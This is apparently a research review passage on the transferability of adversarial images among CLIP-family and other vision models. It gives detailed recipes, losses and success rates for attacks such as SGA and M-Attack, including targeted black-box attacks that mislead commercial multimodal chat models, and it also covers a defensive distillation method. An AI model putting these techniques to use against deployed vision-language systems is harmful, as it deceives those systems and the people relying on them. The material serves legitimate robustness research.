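Adversarial images seem to have transferred better between models with the same backbone than between models from the same source. Images made on LAION's ViT-B/32 left accuracy at 3.6% on OpenAI's ViT-B/32, but at 27.6% on LAION's own ViT-L/14. The same held in the other direction on ImageNet-20, where images made on OpenAI's ViT-B/32 left accuracy at 28.4% on LAION's ViT-B/32, but at 48.1% and 65.4% on OpenAI's own B/16 and L/14.

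The reason LAION's models were better surrogates is less clear. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that ViT-H/14 did best because of its size. That explanation fits the LAION models, but OpenAI's largest model was the worst surrogate on all four tasks. It was also the hardest to fool in the white-box setting, where its accuracy on OxfordPets was 7.0%, compared with at most 1.7% for the other five surrogates. Perhaps the attack's 20 steps made less progress on this model, which would weaken its perturbations against every victim.

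### ConvNeXt victims and smaller budgets

ConvNeXt-XXL was the hardest victim for all four surrogates in the table, but it is also the largest and most accurate model in the pool, so its resistance may not come from its backbone. ConvNeXt-L allows a better comparison because its accuracy on unaltered images is almost the same as that of LAION's ViT-L/14 (91.6% and 91.7%). Adversarial images made with LAION's ViT-H/14 reduced ConvNeXt-L's accuracy to 18.0% and ViT-L/14's to 4.9%. The attack was therefore weaker against the convolutional model, but it still removed about 80% of that model's accuracy. No ConvNeXt served as a surrogate, so the experiment didn't test transfer from a ConvNeXt to a ViT.

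Inkawhich and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget on OxfordPets, using LAION's ViT-B/32 and H/14 together as surrogates. Against ViT-H/14, a white-box target here, the attack often needed only about half the budget to match the damage it did to unseen victims at 16/255. LAION's ViT-L/14 was easier to fool than ConvNeXt-XXL at a given budget. Even 8/255 did severe damage to all three. Random noise at 16/255 had very little effect, so image noise alone does not explain the damage.

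In plots of ImageNet-20 image embeddings, with LAION's ViT-H/14 as the surrogate and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as the victim, the altered images were still mixed in with the clean ones at 4/255. They formed a separate cluster by 8/255 in the surrogate's embedding space, but only at 16/255 in the victim's.

### Transfer beyond CLIP

The perturbations also worked on models that weren't trained to match images with captions. Besides DINOv2, Inkawhich and colleagues tested SWAG, a Meta model trained on photos and their hashtags. Neither model can classify images zero-shot as CLIP does, so they trained a linear classifier on each model's embeddings of OxfordPets images. The table gives each classifier's accuracy after the attack, in percent.

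| Surrogate | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | SWAG ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| LAION ViT-B/32 and H/14 | 38.1 | 11.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 3.2 | 14.7 |
| SWAG ViT-B/16 | 70.3 | 10.6 |
| Both LAION models and DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 2.5 | 4.9 |

Against SWAG, the two CLIP models did about as well as SWAG's own smaller version. DINOv2 was harder to fool from outside its family. Attacks from the CLIP models left it at 38.1%, while attacks from a smaller DINOv2 left it at 3.2%. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) later found a similar pattern on a different task, detecting AI-generated images. It attacked detectors built on CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin, another type of vision transformer. About 56% of attacks transferred between CLIP and Swin, while DINOv2 resisted attacks made on the other two. Attacks made on DINOv2 still fooled the CLIP detector 31% of the time.

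The 2023 experiment also included a targeted attack, which started from random noise rather than a photograph. It took 500 steps towards the caption of a chosen class, again on LAION's ViT-B/32 and H/14. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 assigned the chosen class to 77.8% of the resulting images on OxfordPets and 94.0% on ImageNet-20, compared with about 3% and 5% by chance. A pattern made to match a caption in one model can therefore match it in another. But noise contains no dog or pizza to compete with the target, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a targeted attack on a real photo would transfer.

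### Retrieval attacks between ViT and ResNet

None of the eight checkpoints was a ResNet. The most complete figures for ResNets come from image–text retrieval, in which the model ranks captions for a given image or images for a given caption. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101 CLIP models, which differ mainly in their backbones, on the Flickr30K photos.

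The figures below are for ranking captions, and an attack succeeds if a correct caption no longer ranks first. The perturbation budget for images was only 2/255, and some of the attacks could also replace one word of the caption.

PGD changes only the image, and BERT-Attack changes only the caption. BERT-Attack hides each word in turn to find the one that most affects the caption's embedding, uses the language model BERT to generate replacements, and keeps the most damaging one. Sep-Attack combines PGD and BERT-Attack but computes each change independently. Co-Attack takes the altered caption into account when it perturbs the image, but it uses only one caption per image.

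This is a weakness because each Flickr30K photo has five correct captions, and an image can move away from one while staying close to another. Lu and colleagues examined images that Co-Attack had made on ALBEF and that ALBEF no longer matched to any of their captions. On the ResNet CLIP, 43% of these images still matched a correct caption that the attack had not used.

Their own method, SGA, therefore works with whole sets of captions and image sizes:

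1. Replace one word in each of the image's captions, moving that caption's embedding away from the image's.
2. Perturb the image with PGD so that copies of it at five sizes, from half to one and a half times the original, all move away from all the altered captions.
3. Starting again from the original caption, replace one word to move it away from the perturbed image.

The second step minimises

$$\sum_i \sum_s \cos\big(f_I(g_s(x+\delta)),\, f_T(t'_i)\big)$$

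where *g_s* resizes the image to scale *s* and *t'_i* is the *i*-th altered caption. A perturbation that lowers every term in the sum can't depend on one caption's wording or one exact size.

| Attack | What it alters | ViT to ResNet | ResNet to ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | image | 5.36% | 1.10% |
| BERT-Attack | caption | 30.40% | 27.12% |
| Sep-Attack | both | 30.78% | 28.34% |
| Co-Attack | both | 32.52% | 28.79% |
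| SGA | both | 38.76% | 31.24% |
| SGA, image part only | image | 11.24% | 3.19% |

SGA beat Co-Attack by about six points in transfer from ViT to ResNet and by two and a half points in the other direction. Its gain was much larger between the closely related models ALBEF and TCL, where the success rate was 15.21% with Co-Attack and 45.42% with SGA. In ablations on that pair, the resized copies seemed to help more than the extra captions. The success rate was about 46% with both, 34% with a single image size and 40% with a single caption.

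The third step may reduce transfer. When Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed it in *On Success and Simplicity*, transfer from ALBEF to the ViT CLIP rose from 32.39% to 35.71%, although the altered pairs were slightly closer together on the surrogate. They take this as a sign that the third step overfits to the surrogate.

The headline figures are misleading for attacks that change only the image, because replacing one word of the caption succeeded about 30% of the time with the image unchanged. When the captions were left alone, SGA's images fooled the ResNet 11.24% of the time and the ViT 3.19%. SGA's images alone succeeded 94.11% of the time against the surrogate ViT used to make them.

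Transfer rates also depend on how success is defined. If an attack must push every correct caption out of the top ten instead of just out of first place, the full SGA attack's success rate drops from 38.76% to 11.95% for ViT to ResNet, and from 31.24% to 8.74% for ResNet to ViT.

### Why the two directions differ

On Flickr30K, every attack in the table transferred better from ViT to ResNet than the reverse, and later work found the same. *SA-Attack* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2023) extended SGA with more varied copies of the captions and images, for example by cutting an image into blocks and transforming each block differently. Its transfer rates were 45.72% from ViT to ResNet and 34.85% from ResNet to ViT. Ren and colleagues reran seven earlier attacks alongside their own, SimVLA, and all eight transferred better from ViT to ResNet. The gap was smaller for SimVLA, with 55.56% from ViT to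 ResNet and 50.60% from ResNet to ViT.

The pattern is less consistent on MSCOCO, another set of captioned photos. Lu and colleagues found that Sep-Attack transferred better there from ResNet to ViT (50.44%) than from ViT to ResNet (43.11%). But most of Sep-Attack's success comes from the altered captions, and BERT-Attack, which changes only the captions, showed the same reversal. PGD, which changes only the image, still transferred better from ViT to ResNet (7.32% against 4.88%).

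Lu and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to ViTs being more robust than convolutional networks. Their white-box results support this, with PGD succeeding 86.46% of the time against the ResNet and 70.92% against the ViT. Under the gradient account, a victim model that responds more strongly to small changes is easier to fool with images made on any surrogate.

Images made on other models fool the ResNet only slightly more often than the ViT. SGA images made on ALBEF, with the captions unaltered, fooled the ResNet 12.52% of the time and the ViT 10.92%. This gap seems too small to explain the whole asymmetry between the two. The ViT also seems to be the better surrogate. Images made on it fooled ALBEF 3.86% of the time, compared with 2.09% for images made on the ResNet, although ALBEF has a ViT image encoder itself and may just resemble the ViT more. So the asymmetry probably arises both because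 the ResNet is easier to fool and because the ViT is a better surrogate. Differences like these are a reason to mix backbones, and Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, drew their surrogates evenly from ResNets, ConvNeXts, and base and large ViTs.

### Reconciling the high and low rates

Inkawhich and colleagues found that attacks made with one surrogate could remove most of another model's accuracy, while the image-only retrieval attacks rarely fooled a second CLIP model. These results are compatible because the retrieval attacks had an eighth of the budget, took half as many steps and were transferred between very different backbones.

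Ren and colleagues measured how much the budget matters for retrieval, using ALBEF as the surrogate and the ViT CLIP as the victim. Their rates include the effect of altered captions, which alone gave a little under 30%.

| Attack | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 32.39% | 42.94% | 46.99% |
| SA-AET, a later and more elaborate attack | 37.81% | 55.21% | 71.25% |
| SimVLA | 52.52% | 63.31% | 72.15% |

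With a budget of 2/255, SGA's perturbed images added only a few points to what the captions achieved, but with a budget of 16/255, SA-AET's images contributed more than the captions did. SimVLA's lead over SA-AET also shrank, from almost 15 points at 2/255 to less than one at 16/255.

Reported figures for the same attack on the same kind of model pair can differ considerably. *VEAttack* (2025) reports 53.26% for SGA from a ViT CLIP to a convolutional one, while the three retrieval studies above report between 38% and 40%. This difference is larger than SGA's advantage over Co-Attack.

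### SigLIP and EVA-CLIP

There is much less evidence on newer families. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies attacks on AI agents that must respect price limits, includes a small test on other image encoders. The success rate was 82% on CLIP ViT-L/14, the reference model, 52% on EVA-CLIP-8B, 45% on SigLIP-SO400M and 39% on InternViT-6B, a large vision transformer from outside the CLIP family. The paper rounds these figures and calls the test preliminary.

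Attacks transfer less well to SigLIP than to EVA-CLIP, which fits the idea that transfer weakens as models become less alike, since SigLIP differs more from the original CLIP. But the gap is only seven points, and the models also differ greatly in size. Because the results cover only one direction, they don't show whether SigLIP is a hard target in general or only for attacks made on CLIP.

Transfer to SigLIP may be weaker because it relies on different parts of the image than CLIP does. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ranked the patches of each image by importance to each model and compared the top 20%. The overlap, measured as the number of patches in both top sets divided by the number in either, was 0.156 between SigLIP and a large CLIP model and 0.095 between SigLIP and a base-sized one. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.11, so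 neither pair agreed much more than chance. However, the attention maps of CLIP's own ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16 also highlighted different regions, so the low overlap may not be specific to SigLIP.

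## Experiments that find little transfer

Several studies report that adversarial images made on one model barely affect another. CLIP is both the surrogate and the victim in some of these studies, and only one of the two in others.

### Proxy robustness

In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested transfer between CLIP models with four of OpenAI's original backbones: ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They made adversarial images on each model, using ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255, and measured the other three models' zero-shot accuracy on eight datasets. On several of these, ViT-B/32 lost no more than 20% of its accuracy, whichever model the images were made on. The ViTs were more robust than the ResNets, as they were in the retrieval experiments.

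Fu and colleagues call this resistance "proxy adversarial robustness", meaning that attacks made on one model fail to transfer to another model that has had no special training.

Transfer was also weak at larger perturbation budgets. On images made on ViT-B/32 at 4/255 and 8/255, the other CLIP models kept at least 75% of the accuracy they had on unaltered images. Images made on CLIP also had little effect on ALIGN, a contrastive image–text model designed by Google. Its accuracy fell by at most four percentage points on any of seven datasets. On Caltech256, a set of everyday objects, it fell from 82.0% to 80.7%.

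These results count against the idea that shared training data explains transfer, because OpenAI trained all four of its backbones on the same data with the same objective. Fu and colleagues looked for the same resistance to transfer in small ordinary classifiers and found none. Images made on a ResNet-20 or a VGG-16 reduced the accuracy of other networks from 84–93% to 6–15%. They conclude that differences in architecture may not explain the poor transfer between CLIP models, and conjecture that training an image encoder and a text encoder together leaves more room for models to differ. They give no perturbation budget for this comparison, and such a large drop would be surprising at 1/255.

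### Turning the resistance into a defence

Fu and colleagues used an unmodified ViT-B/16 as a teacher to make a ViT-B/32 sturdier. Earlier methods of this kind required a teacher that had itself gone through adversarial training, which is expensive for a model as large as CLIP. The new method fine-tunes the ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet:

1. Make adversarial images on the ViT-B/32 with two steps of PGD at 1/255.
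2. During a warm-up with a low learning rate, train the ViT-B/32 so that its label probabilities for each altered image match the teacher's for the clean image. Keep a running average of the weights.
3. Raise the learning rate a thousandfold and match the teacher's probabilities for the altered image instead.
4. At the start of each epoch in this second phase, take the midpoint between the current weights and the average from the warm-up.

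The loss in step 3 is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(x_i^a)\,\|\,p_T(x_i^a)\big)$$

where *x_i^a* is an altered image, *p_S* and *p_T* are the student's and teacher's label probabilities, and KL is a measure of difference that is zero when the two agree. The teacher can correct the student because an image that fools the student usually doesn't fool the teacher. The averaging in step 4 limits the damage to the student's ordinary accuracy.

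The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over 16 datasets with a budget of 1/255. AutoAttack is a stronger standard attack, and PMG is an earlier method for hardening CLIP.

| ViT-B/32 model | Unaltered images | PGD, ten steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.9 | 17.4 | 1.7 |
| Hardened with PMG | 55.2 | 30.0 | 5.6 |
| Hardened with the ViT-B/16 teacher | 57.8 | 35.2 | 11.4 |

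The method beat PMG on all three measures. But the first row also shows that ten-step PGD was a weak attack. Even with access to the model's own weights, it left the original ViT-B/32 with 17.4% accuracy, ten times as much as AutoAttack did. On STL10, a set of photos in ten classes, accuracy was 67.8% under PGD and 13.5% under AutoAttack. Many of the images in the 1/255 transfer tests may therefore have failed to fool even their own surrogate, which would make them unlikely to fool other models.

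Combining the two unmodified ViTs into one classifier didn't help much either. Under attack the combination scored 18.1%, about the same as the ViT-B/32 alone. So a single small perturbation seems able to exploit both models' weaknesses if the attacker takes both models into account.

### Sparse patterns on a blank image

*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) found even less transfer with a very different attack. The attack started from a blank white image, changed one random colour value at a time, and kept each change that brought the image's embedding closer to a target caption. After 50,000 tries, about 0.3% of the values had changed, and the result looked like a white square with a few coloured dots. An OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, classified about 94% of these images as the target class.

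An OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 gave the target class for only 1.1% of the patterns. For patterns made on the OpenCLIP model and tested on the original model, the rate was 0.4%, against 0.1% by chance. The patterns were generally fragile, and many failed on the model they were made on after mild JPEG compression or a small crop. Inkawhich and colleagues' targeted images also contained no photograph, but most of them transferred. Their attack changed every pixel, used two surrogates and included random resizing, which may explain the difference.

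### A one-step attack on CLIP

*Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) claims that CLIP resists adversarial images made on ordinary classifiers. The evidence is indirect, because the paper uses CLIP to check the images used to test other models. Its system restyles a photo step by step to mislead a classifier, while a panel of models that includes CLIP checks that the photo still shows the same thing. If the panel's prediction doesn't match the label, the system goes back to the last version that passed. The classifier's score is its accuracy on the restyled photos divided by its accuracy on the originals.

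In one test, Zhang, Liu and colleagues first altered the photos with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), using the classifier's own gradient. FGSM is equivalent to PGD with no random start and a single step of size ε, which here was 0.003 of the full range, slightly less than 1/255. They reasoned that if these images had fooled CLIP, it would have rejected the heavily restyled versions and passed only easy ones, raising the classifier's score.

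The score rose from 57.8% to 65.8%. They treat this as almost no change and take it as a sign that CLIP withstood the attack, but they associate a higher score with a fooled CLIP, so an eight-point rise is poor support for that. They also suggest that the restyling may have erased the FGSM perturbation, in which case the test would provide little evidence about CLIP. Measuring CLIP's accuracy directly on the FGSM images would have been more informative.

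Even a clear result would have been limited evidence, because FGSM is a weak attack. It uses only the gradient at the original image, whereas PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and can change direction. A single step can still be useful for transfer, since two models' gradients tend to be best aligned near the original image. But a model that resists one step of under 1/255 may fail against a longer attack.

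Zhang, Liu and colleagues saw this when they attacked CLIP directly. The probability CLIP gave the true class fell from 67% to 51% after 20 steps and to 18% after 80, by which point the attacker's target had reached 33%.

By contrast, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP was more vulnerable than standard models to transfer-based attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

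### CLIP as a surrogate for ordinary classifiers

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *MF-CLIP*, used CLIP to attack ordinary classifiers. Their attacker had no access to the victim's weights, outputs or training data. The victims were three convolutional networks (EfficientNet, RegNetX and ResNet-18), tested on seven datasets, including pet breeds, flowers, car models and satellite photos. The attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 16/255, and the paper defined the success rate as the absolute drop in accuracy.

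An unmodified CLIP ResNet-50 produced adversarial images that transferred less well than those from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The researchers had expected CLIP to be a good surrogate because it was trained on such varied images.

Their explanation concerns the margin between classes. For an image *x* with the correct caption *t_y* and a wrong caption *t_y'*, the margin is

$$\Delta = \cos\big(f_I(x), f_T(t_y)\big) - \cos\big(f_I(x), f_T(t_{y'})\big)$$

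CLIP's training widens this margin across 400 million very different image–caption pairs, but the margins within one narrow subject may still be small. On a two-dimensional map of CLIP's embeddings of pet photos, cats and dogs form separate clusters, but the breeds within each cluster are crowded together. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues argue that CLIP's boundaries between breeds are therefore poorly defined, which gives an attack little to exploit.

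Narrow margins make a model easier to fool, but they may also make it a worse surrogate. One possible reason is that a small perturbation is then enough to change CLIP's answer, and it need not involve the features that another classifier uses to tell breeds apart. The map is only suggestive, because t-SNE distorts distances.

Their remedy, MF-CLIP, adds a classification layer to CLIP's image encoder and fine-tunes the whole network with a loss that demands wider margins:

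$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\alpha_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\alpha_y + m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\alpha_j}}$$

Here *α_j* is the angle between the image's embedding and the new layer's direction for class *j*, *s* is the length of the embedding, and *m* is 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees. Adding *m* makes the image appear further from its own class than it is, so training has to move its embedding closer to that class's direction. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned on the images they planned to attack, none of which were in the victims' training sets. They then trained a second network to generate the perturbations in one pass, instead of running PGD on each image.

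The table gives the average drop in accuracy over the seven datasets, in percentage points.

| Victim | Best earlier attack | MF-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 41.7 | 53.6 |
| RegNetX | 41.8 | 59.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 38.3 | 54.5 |

In a separate test on ImageNet, MF-CLIP lowered accuracy by 57 to 60 points on the three convolutional networks but by only 25 points on a ViT-B/16.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues credit these gains to the wider margins, but another of their experiments suggests that the margins explain only a small part. They replaced the ImageNet ResNet-50 surrogate in four existing attacks with the fine-tuned CLIP. Against EfficientNet, the average drop in accuracy rose from 19–22 points to 24–28 points, a gain of about six points for each attack. MF-CLIP used the same fine-tuned surrogate and lowered accuracy by 53.6 points, so most of its advantage seems to come from the generator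 network or the images used to train it.

### Why the results disagree

The table sets these experiments beside the one by Inkawhich and colleagues, who found strong transfer.

| Study | Surrogate and victim | Attack and budget | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | CLIP to CLIP with another backbone | PGD, 10 steps, 4/255 and 8/255 | accuracy, untargeted | victims kept at least 75% of clean accuracy |
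| Fu and colleagues | CLIP to ALIGN | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | accuracy, untargeted | fell by at most 4 points |
| Gupta, Pandya and colleagues | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to ViT-B/32 | 50,000 trial edits to a blank image, no ε | targeted, 1,000 labels | 1.1% success |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | ordinary classifier to CLIP | FGSM, 1 step, under 1/255 | indirect, with CLIP as referee | classifier's score rose by 8 points |
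| Zhang, Qiu and colleagues | unmodified CLIP to ordinary classifiers | 16/255 | drop in accuracy, untargeted | less transfer than from an ImageNet model |
| Inkawhich and colleagues | CLIP to other CLIP models | 20 steps with momentum and resizing, 16/255 | accuracy, untargeted | fell from 90.6% to 16–58% on OxfordPets |

The experiments differ in so many ways that comparing their results cannot isolate a cause. Researchers have tested some of these differences in more controlled experiments.

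The best evidence on whether attackers can get the specific wrong answer they want comes from *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). They used several CLIP models to alter photos of ten public figures, steering each photo towards each of the other nine people, with a budget of 8/255. They then asked four chat models that accept images to name the person. Depending on the model, the answer failed to name the real person in 84–96% of cases but named the intended one in only 22–54%. Both ranges cover the same 90 images, so they differ only because they use different definitions of success. The higher range may include photos that a model would have failed to recognise even without the alteration.

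| Possible explanation | Most relevant evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Inkawhich and colleagues, and Ren and colleagues, changed only the budget and found more transfer at larger ones | direct test |
| Number of steps | CLIP's answer changed under a long white-box attack but not after the first 20 steps | direct for white-box attacks, inferred for transfer |
| Targeted or untargeted goal | 22–54% against 84–96% on the same images | direct, but on chat models |
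| Number of labels | images made on LAION's ViT-H/14 removed 56% of victims' accuracy with 20 ImageNet labels and 70% with 100 | partly direct, since the photos also differed |
| Victim outside the CLIP family | the same two LAION surrogates left accuracy at 7.9% on CLIP victims, 11.0% on SWAG and 38.1% on DINOv2 | direct, though CLIP was zero-shot and the others used trained classifiers |

Differences in perturbation budget explain only part of the conflict between results on transfer between CLIP models. Fu and colleagues' victim models kept three-quarters of their accuracy at 8/255, but images crafted on Inkawhich and colleagues' two LAION surrogates did severe damage at the same budget.

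The choice of surrogate may account for much of the remaining difference. Fu and colleagues made their 8/255 images using only a ViT-B/32. When Inkawhich and colleagues used only OpenAI's ViT-B/32, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 still classified 48.1% of the ImageNet-20 images correctly, even though their attack had a budget of 16/255, took twice as many steps, and used momentum and random resizing. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest, though this is an inference, because neither study changed these features one at a time to reconcile its results with the other's.

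A longer list of labels makes a targeted attack harder, so the 1,000 labels in the blank-image experiment help explain its very low success rate. But a longer list makes an untargeted attack easier, so it can't explain why Fu and colleagues' untargeted attacks failed.

The choice of victim models is a likely reason that unmodified CLIP performed poorly as a surrogate in the MF-CLIP study. The budget and goal can't explain the result, since both matched those of Inkawhich and colleagues. A classifier of car models or flowers can rely on details that matter little in CLIP's training, whereas another CLIP model has learned from similarly broad captions. Testing this explanation would require showing the same adversarial images, made with CLIP, to both a CLIP model and an ordinary classifier for the same narrow set of labels.

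## Augmentations and loss functions that raise transfer

To improve transfer, researchers have proposed many additions to attack algorithms, including the momentum and random resizing that Inkawhich and colleagues added to PGD. Most aim to stop the perturbation from overfitting to its surrogate.

### Why a perturbation overfits

An attack overfits to its surrogate much as a model overfits to its training examples. After exploiting the features that many models share, it can keep raising the surrogate's loss by exploiting details of that model's weights.

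Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, altered photos to resemble a target picture. Matching the two whole images brought their embeddings closer together on the surrogates than matching random crops did, but it had the lowest success rate on closed chat models.

Developers often randomly alter training examples to reduce overfitting. An attacker can also randomly alter the adversarial image before each gradient calculation, so that the perturbation has to work on many versions of the image. This effectively varies the surrogate too, because a model that first shrinks its input responds to the pixels slightly differently from one that doesn't.

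### Momentum and three input transformations

Four well-known techniques from work on ordinary image classifiers keep PGD's steps and change only the gradient whose signs PGD uses.

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues introduced momentum in 2018. The attack keeps a running total *m* of its gradients:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})\big)$$

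Here μ sets how much of the old total each step keeps. Dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values gives every step equal weight. For each colour value, gradients that keep the same sign add up, while those that keep changing sign mostly cancel. The attack therefore relies less on small local variations in the surrogate's loss.

Diverse inputs, which Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed in 2019, use the gradient of a randomly resized and padded image:

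$$g_t = \nabla_x J\big(D(x_t)\big)$$

With a fixed probability, *D* resizes the image to a random size and pads it with black pixels; otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. For example, a 224-pixel picture might shrink to 200 pixels and be placed at a random position in a 224-pixel frame. This moves the picture relative to a ViT's patch grid, so the perturbation cannot depend on exact alignment with the grid.

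Dong and colleagues' translation-invariant attack (2019) aims for perturbations that still work when the image shifts by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every shift would be slow, so they assumed that shifting an image simply shifts its gradient. Averaging over the shifts then amounts to blurring a single gradient:

$$g_t = W * \nabla_x J(x_t)$$

*W* is a small grid of weights, usually largest in the middle. The asterisk stands for convolution, which replaces each entry with a weighted average of its neighbours.

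Spectrum simulation, from Yuyang Long and colleagues (2022), alters the image's frequencies:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_x J\Big(\mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x_t + \xi_n) \odot M_n\big)\Big)$$

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and the inverse transform (IDCT) reverses this. The attack adds random noise *ξ* to the image, multiplies the strength of each pattern by a random factor from *M*, and averages the gradient over *N* copies altered this way. Models differ in the frequencies they rely on, so the random factors simulate a range of models.

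### M-Attack

M-Attack, the method that Li and colleagues proposed, uses random crops. It is a targeted attack on multimodal chat models, and it pulls a photo's embedding towards that of a target picture. The surrogates are three CLIP models: ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and a ViT-g/14 trained on LAION-2B. The attack starts from the unaltered photo and repeats these steps 300 times:

1. Cut a random crop from the current adversarial image, covering 50–100% of its area, and enlarge it to full size.
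2. Crop and enlarge the target picture in the same way, with a separate random choice.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the two crops' embeddings on each surrogate, and average the three results.
4. Move each colour value in the adversarial crop by 1/255 in the direction that raises this average, and keep the total change within 16/255.

The attack therefore maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{c,\,c'}\left[\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \cos\Big(f_j\big(c(x+\delta)\big),\, f_j\big(c'(x^*)\big)\Big)\right]$$

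where *c* and *c'* are the random crops and *f_j* is the image encoder of the *j*-th surrogate. Most crops include the middle of the picture, so the attack updates that area most often and gradually draws recognisable parts of the target there. In failed images from earlier attacks, the perturbation was spread almost evenly. The closed models often described those images vaguely, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

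Li and colleagues scored each attack by having the victim model caption both the adversarial image and the target picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. This threshold is generous, since the rating instructions describe scores of 0.3 to 0.5 as the same general theme with different descriptions. Stricter thresholds lower the success rates considerably.

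On 100 images, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% against o1, 78% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li and colleagues wrote keywords for each target by hand. GPT-4o's captions matched at least one keyword for 82% of the images, but every keyword for only 13%.

Smaller perturbation budgets reduced the success rate unevenly. At 8/255, it was 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude 3.5. At 4/255, it was 26%, 11% and 1%, respectively.

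The table shows how the success rate depended on the size of the crops.

| Share of the image in each crop | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40% | 57% | 63% | 0% |
| 10–90% | 90% | 81% | 12% |
| 50–90% | 95% | 85% | 22% |
| 50–100% | 95% | 78% | 26% |

Small crops probably do worse because many of them miss the target's main subject, so successive steps pull the image towards different things. The last two rows are too close to separate with 100 images. (Claude's 26% here became 29% with a smaller step size.)

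Cropping the adversarial image was essential, while cropping the target made little difference. Random rotation and translation worked fairly well in place of crops, but random colour changes did not. This suggests that moving or cutting the picture helps, and that the exact operation matters less. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in their retrieval attack, which uses transformed images to decide which word of a caption to replace. With ALBEF as the surrogate, scaling, rotation and cropping all gave success rates of 49–51% against the ViT CLIP.

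M-Attack did far better than SSA-CWA, an earlier attack that combines spectrum simulation with a search for flat regions of the loss. SSA-CWA succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-4o, 4% on Gemini and 5% on Claude 3.5. But the two attacks also used different surrogates, so these low rates are weak evidence of how well spectrum simulation itself works.

### M-Attack-V2

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that M-Attack's gradients were very unstable, with a cosine similarity close to zero between consecutive steps. Even with the target crop fixed, the similarity between two crops' gradients fell below 0.1 when the crops overlapped by less than 80%.

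They attribute this partly to the fixed patch grid of ViTs, because moving a crop slightly puts different pixels in every patch. A ResNet-50's gradients stayed consistent when the crops overlapped heavily. If this explanation is right, the translation-invariant attack's shortcut should work poorly with ViT surrogates, because it assumes the gradient moves with the image.

M-Attack-V2 makes four changes:

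1. It averages the gradients from ten crops of the adversarial image at each step.
2. It keeps the target nearly whole and adds two similar photos from the COCO dataset as extra targets, with a combined weight of 0.3.
3. It uses momentum and also scales down colour values with unusually large gradients, as the Adam optimiser does.
4. It uses four surrogates: ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32, and LAION's ViT-B/32 and ViT-bigG/14.

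Averaging over crops helps for the same reason as averaging over surrogates: the part of the gradient specific to each crop partly cancels. If these parts have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, then the variance after averaging *K* crops is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With ten crops and no correlation, averaging reduces the variance to 10% of its original value. With a correlation of 0.1, the bound is 19%, and adding crops cannot bring it below 10%. In practice, the similarity between successive gradients rose from near zero to about 0.2.

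The table compares the two versions at 16/255, on 100 image pairs and on 1,000.

| Victim | M-Attack, 100 pairs | V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
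| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |

The improvement on the GPT-6 models is large and holds on the bigger sample. The component tests are noisier. In them, the full attack succeeded 68% of the time on Astra and 58% on Luna, compared with 60% and 76% above, although the settings appear to be the same. Removing the averaged crops lowered success to 57% on Astra and 44% on Luna, and removing the extra targets as well lowered it to 49% and 32%. This last version kept the new surrogates and the momentum but beat the original M-Attack by only eight or nine points, so most of the gain seems to come from the crops and targets.

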